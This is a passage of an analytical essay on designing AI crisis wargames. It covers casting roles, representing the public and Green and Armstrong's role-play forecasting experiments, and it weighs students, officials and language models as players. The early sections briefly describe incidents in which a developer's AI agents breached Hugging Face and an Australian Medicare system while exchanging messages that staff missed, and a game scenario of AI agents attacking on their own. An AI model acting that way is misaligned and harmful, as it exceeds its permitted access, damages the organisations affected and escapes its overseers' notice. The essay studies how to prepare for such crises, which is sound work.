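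| Outside investigators | Absent | Facilitator | Played in some sessions, as part of the AI safety community |
| US President and cabinet | Played | Played | Played |
| US Congress | Absent | Facilitator | Facilitator |
| Federal regulators such as the FTC | Absent | Played, as part of the US government | Played, as part of the US government |
| State prosecutors and courts | Absent | Facilitator | Facilitator |
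| Third countries | Absent | Facilitator | Played in some sessions, as Europe |
| Press and public | Absent | Facilitator | Played in some sessions |

The gaps in RAND's column matter less than they appear to, because an exercise about what a cabinet needs to know does not need a player for every company that might be attacked. RAND Europe's sessions cast officials as the cabinets of Germany, the Netherlands and France. The AI Futures Project's column combines roles from a series of games, and no single game has room for all of them, so the column looks better than one for any single session would.

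All three exercises have players for the President or the President's advisers, who were not prominent in either incident. Two have a role for China, which took no visible part in the incidents. That is not a reason to drop those roles, because two contained incidents involving one developer's agents can show that a role is useful but not that it is unnecessary. OpenAI identified its own agents within days of Hugging Face's announcement, so the American and Chinese governments had little time to suspect each other. If the attacker had remained unknown for a month and the target had been a power grid, both governments would probably have mattered a great deal.

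An organiser with one spare seat should give it to the attacked organisation. In both incidents that organisation could close the affected system without asking anyone, and at Hugging Face it also had evidence that the developer lacked. Congress is easier to leave to the facilitator, who can send the developer a list of questions and a deadline without inventing much.

### Employees who can object, leak or leave

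In the July incident, OpenAI's employees appear mainly as people whose knowledge did not reach the right leaders. Giving the safety team a player, as in the Montréal session, will not reproduce this failure if that player sits next to the chief executive, because someone who spots agents exchanging messages will just say so. The organiser could seat the two apart, bury the important alert among ten trivial ones, and allow the safety team one message to management per round. If the warning still gets through every time, it is because the players know they are in a game about AI going wrong and read every alert with that in mind.

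Employees can also pressure their leaders in public, as some did in July 2026 with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that lawmakers were partly responding to him. The evidence is thin. Hawley's letter is dated the day after Coxon's announcement, but its six pages draw on METR's investigation, which had come out two weeks earlier.

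A lone employee player can resign or talk to a journalist, but cannot show whether colleagues would join in. Suppose a game has three employee players, who decide in secret whether to sign a letter demanding a pause. The chief executive gives in if enough of them sign, and otherwise dismisses those who did. Each player thinks that each of the others is as likely to sign as not. If two signatures are enough, a player who signs has a 75 per cent chance of success, because only one of the other two has to join. If all three must sign, the chance is 25 per cent. A player willing to risk the job at even odds would sign if two signatures were enough but not if three were needed, even with the same opinion of the company. Because the threshold can determine whether the staff rebel, the organiser should choose it openly and try more than one.

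Former employees of AI companies are the obvious choice for these roles, since they know what staff can see and what they risk by objecting. But people who left in protest may be more willing to rebel than those who stayed. At least one player in an employee role should have a brief that favours faster AI development, because many people join AI companies to build powerful AI.

### Ways to represent the public

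A player can represent the public, as in the Montréal session. That player can do things the organiser did not expect, such as starting a boycott or forgiving a company that apologises quickly. However, one player gives millions of people a single opinion, as the public team in The Endgame did.

A score takes less effort. The closest thing in the three exercises is Intelligence Rising's check on internal stability, though it represents opposition in Congress more than voters' opinions. In a Medicare game, the government might start with ten points of public trust and lose one for each week that it keeps a breach secret. The main attraction of a score is that players would see silence reducing public trust while they were still deciding what to do. But they would be learning the designer's view of the public, and real Australians might care more about whether the agent saw their medical records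 than about how long the government waited.

Intelligence Rising decides elections by dice, which prevents the facilitator from choosing a convenient winner but leaves the result unexplained. If the odds stay fixed, a president who hides an AI disaster is as likely to win as one who prevents it. The designer can adjust the odds for what the president has done, but must then decide how much voters care about it, just as with a score.

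Polls give the designer a better starting point because they show disagreement that a single player hides. An August survey by JWS Research, cited by The Straits Times, found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, while 28 per cent were conflicted and 10 per cent unsure. In the United States, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to CBS News. These polls don't show what people would do about their opinions, and the Australian survey was too early to capture reactions to the Medicare announcement. An organiser with more time could give a fresh sample of people the news from each turn and ask them again.

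Another option is a panel of ordinary citizens who hear the evidence, question the players and make a recommendation. The organisers' descriptions of the three exercises mention no such panel. For the Medicare breach, twelve Australians could question the OpenAI player and the minister about the delay, then explain what would have satisfied them, which a score or a poll cannot do. But twelve people are too few to measure opinion. If 44 per cent of the population see AI as a risk, a random panel of twelve will contain between three and eight such people about nine times in ten. The panel also becomes less like the public as it learns more, since most voters will see only a headline.

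In the real case, public anger reached OpenAI through politicians. The KBC report describes a committee of twelve Labor, Liberal and independent members questioning Kwon in public. A game could imitate this by casting two or three legislators from different parties, giving each the same poll, and letting them decide what to demand from the company. Like real politicians, they would exaggerate some opinions and ignore others, and the OpenAI player would have to decide whether to face them in person or send a deputy.

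## Students in role and experts without one: forecasting real conflicts

The organisers of the three AI exercises cannot check their players' decisions against real ones, because the crises they simulate have not happened. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green of Victoria University of Wellington and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School avoided this problem by simulating disputes between real parties and counting how often the players reached the same decision as those parties. Green (2005) reports in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that he could find no research besides his own and Armstrong's that compared forecasting methods this way.

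*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with an example from New Zealand's electricity industry. When the country split up its state-owned generator in 1999, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the rival companies. The executives ignored the result because the players' trading was so different from what they believed companies would do. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

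### The nurses' dispute, step by step

A dispute over nurses' pay illustrates Green's procedure. The nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller increase than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency appointed a mediator. Green wrote descriptions of the dispute and of each role with help from the chief negotiators on both sides.

Each group had five players: two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. Most were university students who took part for 25 New Zealand dollars. Green asked nearly all the players which side they would tend to identify with in a pay dispute and cast them accordingly, giving the mediator's role to people without a strong preference. One person did not want to play a real individual and withdrew, so Green changed the names.

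The players read their own role, then the description of the dispute. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and agreed when to meet. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts. If the two sides had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour. Each player then picked the group's decision from a list of three, and players who had run out of time picked the one they thought they would have reached.

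Eighteen of the 22 groups matched the real settlement. Another 22 people read the same material and predicted the outcome without playing, and 15 of them were right. Seven of 14 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, were also right. This dispute was fairly easy to predict, and the gap between 18 and 15 could be luck, so the case for role-play depends on results across different conflicts.

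The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for eight conflicts, three of which Green added in 2005. "Guessing" is the chance of picking the right decision from the list at random.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupying a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and club owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
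| An appliance maker and a supermarket chain | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| The takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers divided over a new steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The students in role did best in all eight conflicts. If they had been no better than the game theorists, their chance of coming out ahead every time would have been 1 in 256. Few people expect this result. Before his talks, Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. Their median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for novices in role.

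A single session is still unreliable. Only 4 of 10 groups predicted how the telephone takeover ended, so an organiser who ran one session would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. The most common result across all the sessions was right for seven of the eight conflicts, missing only the Dutch artists, while the game theorists' most common answer was right for three. An AI game run once with a given cast also produces only one result, which may not be the most common one.

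### Experts, and people who only imagine the roles

Game theorists know about strategy in general but may never have been in a pay negotiation, so Green and Armstrong also asked people with experience of conflicts. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, about one in three forecasts was correct when experts used no formal method. Forecasters who compared the conflict with similar past ones in a structured way were correct 45 per cent of the time.

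Negotiators are often told to imagine themselves in the other side's position. To test this advice, Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then predict its decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. In the version published in 2011, Green and Armstrong conclude that thinking hard about a conflict is not enough to predict the parties' decisions.

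The result fits Heuer's view that acting out a role works better than imagining it. It is also a problem for any facilitator who has to invent Beijing's replies because, however much she knows about China, she is imagining the role, as the naval students did.

### What happens when the parties meet

Knowing more about the parties from the role descriptions does not explain the players' advantage in two of the conflicts. Armstrong (2001) reports in *Role Playing*, a chapter of the handbook *Principles of Forecasting*, that he gave 48 pairs of forecasters the role descriptions for the supermarket and museum disputes and asked them to discuss events from the parties' point of view. Their predictions were almost identical to those of forecasters who had not seen the roles. Extra time does not explain the players' advantage either. According to Green, game theorists who spent 40 minutes or more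 on a conflict were right slightly less often than those who spent less.

Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is a chain of reactions, and a lone forecaster has to guess every one. Management makes an offer, the union responds, and management responds to that. If the forecaster had a 70 per cent chance of guessing each reaction correctly (an invented figure), his chance of guessing four in a row would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. A player in the union's role doesn't have to guess what management will say next, because the player in management's role says it.

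But a player may also respond differently from the real union, and those errors add up in the same way. So the explanation works only if players' reactions match those of the real parties more often than forecasters' predictions do. The scores suggest that they do, but they cover only final decisions, so they cannot show at which step the forecasters went wrong.

Discussion within one side seems to matter as well. Armstrong ran sessions in 12 countries in which players acted as the board of Upjohn, a drug company. American regulators wanted its drug Panalba off the market, but nobody played the regulators. None of the 83 boards withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn did. Only 2 per cent of 71 people who answered for themselves, without a role, would have kept selling it.

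Armstrong also describes an experiment by Brief, Dukerich and Doran, who asked 44 people to imagine being board members and vote by post. Thirty-nine per cent voted to withdraw the drug, but when subjects met as boards, no board did so. If boards of seven had simply counted votes like these, about 27 per cent would have had a majority for withdrawal, so something in the meetings evidently changed people's minds. An organiser who has one player run an AI developer may therefore get a more scrupulous company than one run by three or four players.

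Panalba is also the only case in which game theorists did better than role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. Green suggests that game theory describes well a board that pursues its own interests without an opponent in the room. He left the case out of his later comparison because only one party was present.

### Armstrong's casting advice

Armstrong recommends players who are "somewhat similar" to the people they represent. He would recruit closely matching players if they cost little more, but thinks the money is usually better spent on more sessions. He acknowledges that his evidence for this is thin. A 1977 review by Mandel found that political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices, and a 1980 study by Ashton and Krammer found considerable similarities between the decisions of students and other people. He also cites Zimbardo's simulated prison, in which students played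 guards and inmates so convincingly that the experiment had to stop early. None of this shows that the players decided as the real people would have, since two kinds of player can make similar decisions and both be wrong.

Green made two small checks against real outcomes. For the steel plant, he asked "natural leaders" in one session to play the chairman and people good with numbers to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of the eight groups cast this way were right, compared with five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. For the nurses' dispute, he formed two groups from people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. They talked for an hour and a half, longer than the students, without reaching an agreement. When asked what would have happened if they had continued, both groups chose the real settlement.

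Those two groups provide nearly all the evidence about experts who played a role. The averages below come from different sets of conflicts, but the lack of an average for experts in a role matters more than small differences between the others.

| | Judged without playing | Imagined the roles | Played the roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 31% | 33% | 62% |
| Experts | About one in three | 31% | Two groups, in the nurses' dispute |

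Reading along the top row, interaction roughly doubles accuracy. Reading down the first two columns, expertise adds almost nothing to a forecast made without interaction. It could still add something to a role-play. A former trade negotiator who makes poor predictions at her desk may respond very realistically to an actual offer. The experiments therefore give an organiser good reason to prefer students in role to a panel of experts giving opinions, but they hardly bear on the choice between students and officials for the same seat. (Other researchers have compared player pools directly, although without a real outcome to score them against.)

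Armstrong also suggests casting two people for each party if the real number is unknown, so that they can reinforce each other's roles. He advises having players read their role before the description of the situation, because people interpret the facts differently once they know whose side they are on. He does not know whether players should act as they would themselves in the role or as they believe the real person would, so he recommends running some sessions each way and trusting the results less if they differ. RAND's "light roleplay" mixes the two approaches within one session, so its results can't be compared this way.

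### Objections to the experiments

The *International Journal of Forecasting* printed several commentaries with Green's 2002 paper. Erev, Roth, Slonim and Barron, and separately Goodwin, suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better than the ones Green had chosen. Armstrong, by contrast, argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the design had favoured the game theorists. He was not a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues had supplied 119 of the 158 role-play results. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the critics' concerns did not undermine his conclusion.

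Green gave a better reply three years later. He looked up studies in which game theorists had made predictions about real conflicts, worked out which types they preferred, and added three conflicts to match. The game theorists scored 26 per cent on the earlier conflicts and 39 per cent on the new ones, while the students in role scored 61 and 63 per cent. Green still concedes that eight conflicts are a small sample and that he may have unintentionally picked unsuitable ones because he needed cases with plenty of available information.

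Researchers may also choose conflicts because they ended surprisingly, which would make any forecaster seem less accurate. The table gives some reason to suspect this. In three conflicts (the artists, the footballers and the supermarket), all from Armstrong's early work, students judging alone did worse than guessing. They averaged 11 per cent on those three, while students in role averaged 55. On the other five, students judging alone averaged 43 per cent and students in role 66. The advantage of role-play is about half as large in those five, but it is still large. One of the three surprising cases was also a true forecast, because Armstrong published his prediction of a football strike before the strike began.

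The list of possible decisions is harder to defend. For six of the eight conflicts, Green and Armstrong wrote the list after the dispute was over, when they already knew which decision had to be on it. A short list also makes a correct guess fairly likely, and its wording can determine which group scores higher. In the football case, 88 per cent of the game theorists expected a strike, but they disagreed about its length, and Green counted only a long strike as correct. If the options had been "strike" and "no strike", they would have scored 88 per cent instead of 29. Armstrong describes the students' 60 per cent as the share of sessions that led to a strike, whereas Green treats it as the share that matched the long strike, so it is unclear how the students would have compared with the game theorists on the shorter list.

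Green partly addressed this problem by asking five people to rate how useful each listed option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10, which gives credit for near misses. The students in role averaged 6.6 and the game theorists 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for picking at random. But the ratings can't correct for a list that omits what the parties might have done.

Another complaint is that the experiments tested game theorists rather than game theory. Only 21 of the 558 specialists whom Green first approached sent back forecasts, and five students trained in game theory found little sign that those respondents had used it. This matters to game theorists, but less to someone casting a crisis game, who would be inviting the specialists themselves.

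### An AI crisis with Beijing in it

In some ways, an escaped AI model is the kind of problem for which Armstrong recommends role-play. He expects it to help most when two parties are in conflict, the change is large, and little is known about similar events. Experts then have no experience to draw on. Comparing the crisis with past cases was the next most accurate method in Green's thesis, but it works badly if there are none.

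The conflict most like a US–China crisis is the one between Iraq and Syria in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, and Iraq, which depended on the river, was massing troops on the border. Saudi Arabia called the two governments together. The players had to decide whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would voluntarily release more water. Nine of ten groups of students chose the peaceful outcome, which is what happened, so they evidently did not need to be Iraqi or Syrian officials to get it right. But the case was comparatively easy, since half of the students who judged alone and six of eight game theorists also chose correctly.

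The students also had a good brief. Green wrote it from a published account of the dispute and later research, and had experts review it. Nobody can do this for a crisis that has not happened. The brief for a Chinese team would have to state what Beijing wants from Washington and how much it fears the escaped model, and an American author who is mirror-imaging will give Beijing his own government's priorities. The players can then interact realistically and still produce a result that reflects the author's opinion of China. Armstrong recommends having different people write briefs independently and running about five sessions with each. If the Chinese team cooperates under one brief and refuses under another, the organiser learns that the outcome depends on a fact about Beijing that she doesn't know.

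Most AI games also have too many parties for this evidence to apply directly. Armstrong's example of a large role-play is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students predict whom an American party will nominate for president. In the 12 contests for which there were also opinion polls, the convention and the polls were each right eight times. A game with a dozen actors may be good for discovering unexpected moves, but Armstrong would not expect its forecasts to have the same advantage as those from a game with few parties. If one of the parties is an AI, the players also lack the kind of ordinary experience that students could draw on when they played nurses or shopkeepers.

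An organiser who wants a forecast could instead take one decision out of the larger crisis, such as whether Beijing will share data about its networks when Washington asks. Two students would play each government for an hour. Ten such sessions take 40 player hours, slightly less than one four-hour game with twelve people. They would reveal little about how the whole crisis unfolds, but they would produce ten results for the same decision, which is a better basis for a forecast than the single result a full game gives for each of its many decisions.

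The organiser could also test her players on events with known outcomes before relying on them. In the Medicare breach, the Australian government told the public 14 days after OpenAI's email. She could disguise the company and the country, put two players on each side, and ask whether the government will announce the breach within three days, within three weeks or later. Running the sessions with Australians and then with Americans would test whether foreigners can play that government, which is much easier than playing Beijing. A disguised version of an old dispute between Washington and Beijing would be a harder test, which she could give to her intended Chinese team.

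## The same decision put to students, officials, experts and language models

Green and Armstrong's experiments do not show whether a student and an official would act differently in the same role. Other researchers have given the same invented problem to several kinds of people, which can show whether two groups differ but not which group is right.

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave the same counterterrorism decision to American military officers and to students at a public university. More than 90 per cent of the officers wanted to act, while over a third of the students recommended doing nothing. Mintz and colleagues concluded that researchers who let students play national security policymakers may get biased results, but thought students might still be able to represent the public.

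### Fifty officers and forty-six students

*Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty* (Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) gives a longer account of what appears to be the same experiment. The students were undergraduates from political science courses at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, were taking a leadership course at the National Defense University.

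Each person sat alone at a computer and decided which technology the US administration should pursue to detect weapons of mass destruction. The screen showed a grid with four options and three considerations (military, economic and political). Clicking one of the twelve boxes revealed a short assessment of that option and a score between −10 and +10.

| Choice | Students | Officers |
|---|---|---|
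| Sensors at border crossings | 15 (33%) | 30 (60%) |
| Environmental monitors | 3 (7%) | 3 (6%) |
| Systems for local emergency responders | 12 (26%) | 13 (26%) |
| Do nothing | 16 (35%) | 4 (8%) |
| Total | 46 | 50 |

The groups differ by 27 percentage points in the share who chose to do nothing. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 42 points. The officers were almost certainly more willing to act, but the exact figure is unreliable.

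The officers did not necessarily choose better. Doing nothing had the highest total score on the grid, and Vedlitz and colleagues warn military planners about officers' preference for action. They also suggest more sympathetic explanations. The officers may have treated the choice as a budget decision, in which experienced people don't turn down money, or believed that any solution was better than none in the war on terror. Bram (2025), a political scientist who has run five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, likewise argues in *Elitism versus Populism* that people may trust political elites too much.

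The officers also read less, opening 9.0 of the twelve boxes on average, compared with 11.3 for the students. About 82 per cent of the officers settled for an option that was good enough instead of looking for the best one, compared with 60 per cent of the students. Vedlitz and colleagues think experienced people need less information. If an organiser puts the decisive fact on the last page of a role brief, officers may miss it even when students read and use it.

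The experiment cannot show which difference between the groups mattered, because the officers had military training but were also older and had chosen a different career. A diplomat or a Treasury official might have behaved more like the students. Vedlitz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with similar software in which college students and Air Force commanders gave similar results.

### Different choices, similar reactions

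Two groups can make different choices and still react the same way when the situation changes. Vedlitz and colleagues tested this by telling half of each group that there was a 90 per cent chance of Congress funding at least one of the technologies, and the other half that there was a 10 per cent chance of it funding none. The odds are the same, but the two texts gave different reasons for them.

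The optimistic wording raised the share choosing the option that the researchers counted as correct from 15 to 46 per cent among students and from 11 to 38 per cent among officers. These figures are rough because the researchers defined "correct" slightly differently for the two groups and appear to have averaged subgroups without weighting them by size. Among people who traded one consideration off against another, the wording made a difference of only 11 percentage points for students and 5 for officers.

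A second change had opposite effects. Half of each group read that the technologies would very probably work, and the other half that many scientists doubted it. To see how people searched the grid, the researchers counted two kinds of move. If *a* is the number of moves between boxes about the same option, and *d* is the number of moves between boxes about the same consideration, the search index is

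*I* = (*a* − *d*)/(*a* + *d*).

The search-order score runs from −1, for someone who compares all the options on one consideration before going on to the next, to +1, for someone who studies one option at a time. Doubt about the technologies moved the officers from −0.17 to 0.42 and the students from 0.42 to −0.01, though the students' shift narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The officers opened slightly fewer boxes when they were uncertain, 8.96 against 9.12, although Vedlitz and colleagues write that uncertainty made them seek more information.

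In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer brought together 26 studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and on other people. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and the like. The officers-and-students experiment was one of the 26. He compared how much each group's answers changed when the researchers changed the situation. If *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the elites' answers before and after a change, and *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the public's, he measured

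(*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*P*₁ − *P*₀).

This is zero if both groups move by the same amount, however far apart they started. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in 39 of Kertzer's 162 comparisons, but in only 19 (12 per cent) after he corrected for the false alarms that so many tests would produce.

Mintz and Kertzer therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mintz and colleagues stress that officers and students chose differently. Kertzer found that such groups usually react similarly, which can be true even when their choices differ.

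Guntermann and Lenz (2022), though, argue in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that Kertzer's result is weaker than it looks. When they removed 23 comparisons that did not test a political decision properly and combined similar ones from the same study, the share of significant differences rose to 23 per cent. They were more worried that most of the changes in the 26 studies hardly affected anyone. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elites. If both groups ignore a new sentence in the scenario, their reactions will match, but that does not show how they react to news that matters.

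The public reacted differently from the elites to 19 (63 per cent) of the 30 changes that did move the elites. That figure is probably too high, because selecting cases in which elites reacted strongly will include some in which they seemed to react only by chance, and the public is unlikely to show the same chance reaction. So an organiser can expect students and officials to react alike to many small changes in a scenario, but can't safely assume they will do so for large ones, such as the news in Robot Insurgency that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves.

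Guntermann and Lenz also compared what the two groups chose when nobody had changed anything. Across all the questions, elites' and other people's answers had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. This does not necessarily contradict Mintz and colleagues, because a correlation ignores constant differences. If officials favoured military force 20 points more often than the public on every question, the correlation would still be 1.

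### A back channel tested on students

Suppose a game designer wants to know whether a back channel to Beijing would make an American team less likely to mobilise its forces after a cyberattack. She runs the game many times with the channel and many times without it.

| Players | Teams that mobilise without the channel | Teams that mobilise with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
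| Officials | 70% | 55% | −15 points |

If all her players are students, she will measure the channel's effect correctly but wrongly tell her sponsor that mobilisation is unlikely. Officials would mobilise more often than not, even with the channel.

Measuring the effect with officials is hardly practical, because it would take too many of them. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 15 per cent requires about 120 teams for each version, or 240 in all, whereas RAND ran Robot Insurgency only four times.

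The students' reaction may also mislead her even if it matches the officials' at every step, because in a game with several turns, the choices in one turn determine the situation in the next. Suppose the channel opens only in the second turn. For both students and officials, it prevents a clash in half of the games in which American forces have stayed at home, but in only a tenth of those in which they have already moved. Student teams mobilise in 30 per cent of games, so the channel works in 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38 per cent of them. Official teams mobilise in 70 per cent, so it works in 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 per cent. The student games therefore make the channel look about 1.7 times as effective as it would be with officials.

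She can correct this with a small number of officials. They play only the first turn, so she can see how often they mobilise. The students then play the second turn from both starting points, and she weights their results by how often the officials made each first move. In the example this gives the right answer, 22 per cent. Each official spends half an hour instead of an afternoon.

The method is limited when one group is already nearly unanimous. Only 8 per cent of the officers chose to do nothing, so new information could not have reduced that share by 15 points, though it could have among the students.

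### Experts and novices in repeated crisis games

People in these experiments mostly decided alone, whereas players in a crisis game usually decide together. Most games cannot show whether experts and novices differ as groups, because organisers rarely repeat a game with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) use the International Crisis Wargame to develop a more experimental approach. They think the immersive nature of wargames and the guild-like communities around them have often kept social science out of wargaming.

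Schneider's game about cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems had 580 players in 115 teams. Each team made one decision, so a comparison has only 115 results. If half the teams consisted of experts and half of novices, their results would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the organiser to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is about as large as the surprising gap between the officers and the students. If every team mixed experts with novices, the organiser could only test whether teams with more experts decided differently.

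In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL, a game about nuclear conflict, to test whether players would use nuclear weapons more readily if their arsenals included weapons with tailored effects as well as high-yield ones. Players had only high-yield weapons in 210 games and both types in 216. Nuclear use was slightly more common when players had both, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result held when the researchers excluded the last round, when players had no later rounds to consider.

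Differences between demographic groups were also slight and mostly not significant, but this is not good evidence that who plays makes no difference. Even comparing all 210 games of one version with all 216 of the other gives a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, for an action that players take about half the time. If experts had played only 20 games of each version, the margin would be about 31 points. An expert team could behave quite differently and the data would still show only a "slight trend".

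Reddie (2024) still lists sample bias among the problems of wargaming, along with bias from sponsors and from the people who decide the results of moves, and writes that researchers are "only beginning to understand these laboratory effects". An organiser therefore has much less evidence about crises played by teams than the 26 studies provide about individual decisions.

### A Taiwan crisis for people and models

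Using language models as players would solve the problem of small samples, since an organiser can run the same game a thousand times overnight. Schneider, who directs crisis simulations at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, counts human players among the essential features of a wargame, along with rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, so a game played only by models would not qualify. Whether the models choose as people would is more important than what the game is called.

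The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* is the briefing for a game, set in 2026, that would suit such a test. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, which will require up to 1,000 American advisers on the island. China has held exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. When an American destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, Chinese militia boats block its way and fire at a helicopter bringing help. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not return fire.

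He asks for permission to switch on a new AI defence system that tells friend from foe and decides which targets the ships should fire at first. The system has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can leave the decision to fire to a human or make that decision itself, which improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent. The President wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

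The committee that advises him has six roles: the deputy national security adviser, the deputy heads of the Defense and State Departments and of national intelligence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the commander of American forces in the region. Its members recommend whether to use the system and what outcome the United States should aim for within the week. As in RAND's exercises, nobody plays China.

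This game makes it easy to compare different kinds of players. Every team faces the same decision and gets the same written briefing, which a language model can also read. Players fill in a survey before they start, so researchers can connect their choices with their experience. Researchers could also change one sentence of the briefing, for instance by cutting the advantage of full autonomy to 5 per cent, and see whether experts, students and models change their recommendations by the same amount.

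But the briefing takes away part of what experienced officials would bring. It asks players to cooperate and says the game is not about "internal politics" or rivalry between the armed services, so a State Department official who would normally fight the Pentagon's proposal is discouraged from doing so. As a result, a model that agrees too readily with its colleagues would look more like a human expert than it would in a game that let officials argue.

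If the models' choices matched the experts', an organiser could use a model in place of experts for this decision and perhaps for similar ones, though both might be wrong. The match would not show that the same model can play Beijing, which is not a role in the game.

### What Snow Globe can do

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has built Snow Globe, a system that uses language models to play open-ended wargames. In-Q-Tel develops some of the games with the CIA. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) explain that most earlier attempts to automate wargames gave players a fixed list of actions. They describe Snow Globe's central innovation as its ability to respond to any move a player thinks of and make up new events in reply.

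A model in Snow Globe can play an ally or an adversary, assist a human player, write new developments or judge how the game turned out. Organisers can also run the same game many times without people to look for possible outcomes. In some games, the models played historical foreign leaders. In-Q-Tel's researchers wrote the role briefs using public information about the leaders' politics and leadership styles from sites such as Wikipedia. Brennan and colleagues found that these characters could change the course of a game considerably. This means that the brief affects how a model plays, but it doesn't show that the real leader would have done the same.

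The claims for the system are mostly about assistance. In April 2025, six people worked on a response to a crisis between fictional countries, each helped by an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The players chose assistants with set temperaments, such as an "Aggressor" that preferred the most forceful option and a "Pacifist" that preferred the mildest. The humans made the decisions, so the game did not test whether a model can replace a player.

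The players liked it, giving an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. Everyone who responded said their assistant seemed accurate, and three quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. The survey must have had four respondents, since three quarters of six people is not a whole number. With so few, one more unhappy player would have changed the results noticeably. The players' impression of accuracy is also weak evidence, because they may not know the right answer either.

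The player with the most experience of writing instructions for AI systems varied their requests to the assistant more than the others did, worked harder to improve its answers, and was the only one to ask for sources and reasoning. If every cabinet member in a future game has an AI adviser, as officials in a real crisis probably would, a cast made up only of AI researchers will use the advisers more carefully than most politicians would.

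Brennan and colleagues report a more serious problem from their earlier tests. Mistral 7B, a small model, often steered towards diplomatic negotiation even when its role called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. The team also tried to tailor assistants to individual players and was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. If an organiser casts such a model as both the American and the Chinese government, the two may reach a peaceful settlement because the same model is playing both sides and tends to negotiate.

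The models available in October 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and they may well stay in character better, since the larger models in these tests already did. But a model can stay in character perfectly and still predict a real person's behavior poorly. A consistent Aggressor shows how the model portrays aggression, while a real general whom everyone calls aggressive may be cautious about the one issue that matters in the crisis.

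Brennan and colleagues see language models' tendency to invent things, which most people complain about, as a benefit here because a model has to combine facts with the fictional world of the game. They are right that a player cannot look up a fictional country's goals. Inventing a real country's goals is risky, since a fluent, detailed and invented account of Beijing's position looks just like an informed one. If the same model also decides whether Beijing's moves succeed, nobody in the game is left to notice that the account was invented.

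### A thousand runs of one model

Running a model many times reduces chance error but does not reduce a bias that every run shares. Suppose 60 per cent of officials would switch on the AI defence system in the Hoover game, and a model does so in 80 per cent of runs. A sample of 25 officials would usually give an answer between 41 and 79 per cent, too wide a range to be much use. A thousand runs of the model would usually give an answer between about 78 and 82 per cent. This looks far more convincing, but it is about 20 points too high, and the organiser could not tell that from the model's results alone.

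The model may still be good enough for measuring the effect of a change, for the same reason that students may be. If shrinking the advantage of full autonomy lowers the model's rate of choosing it from 80 to 60 per cent, it might lower the officials' rate from 60 to 40. But the organiser has to check this with people first. She could give both versions to a few dozen officials and to the model, and then use the model only for further versions that resemble the ones she tested.

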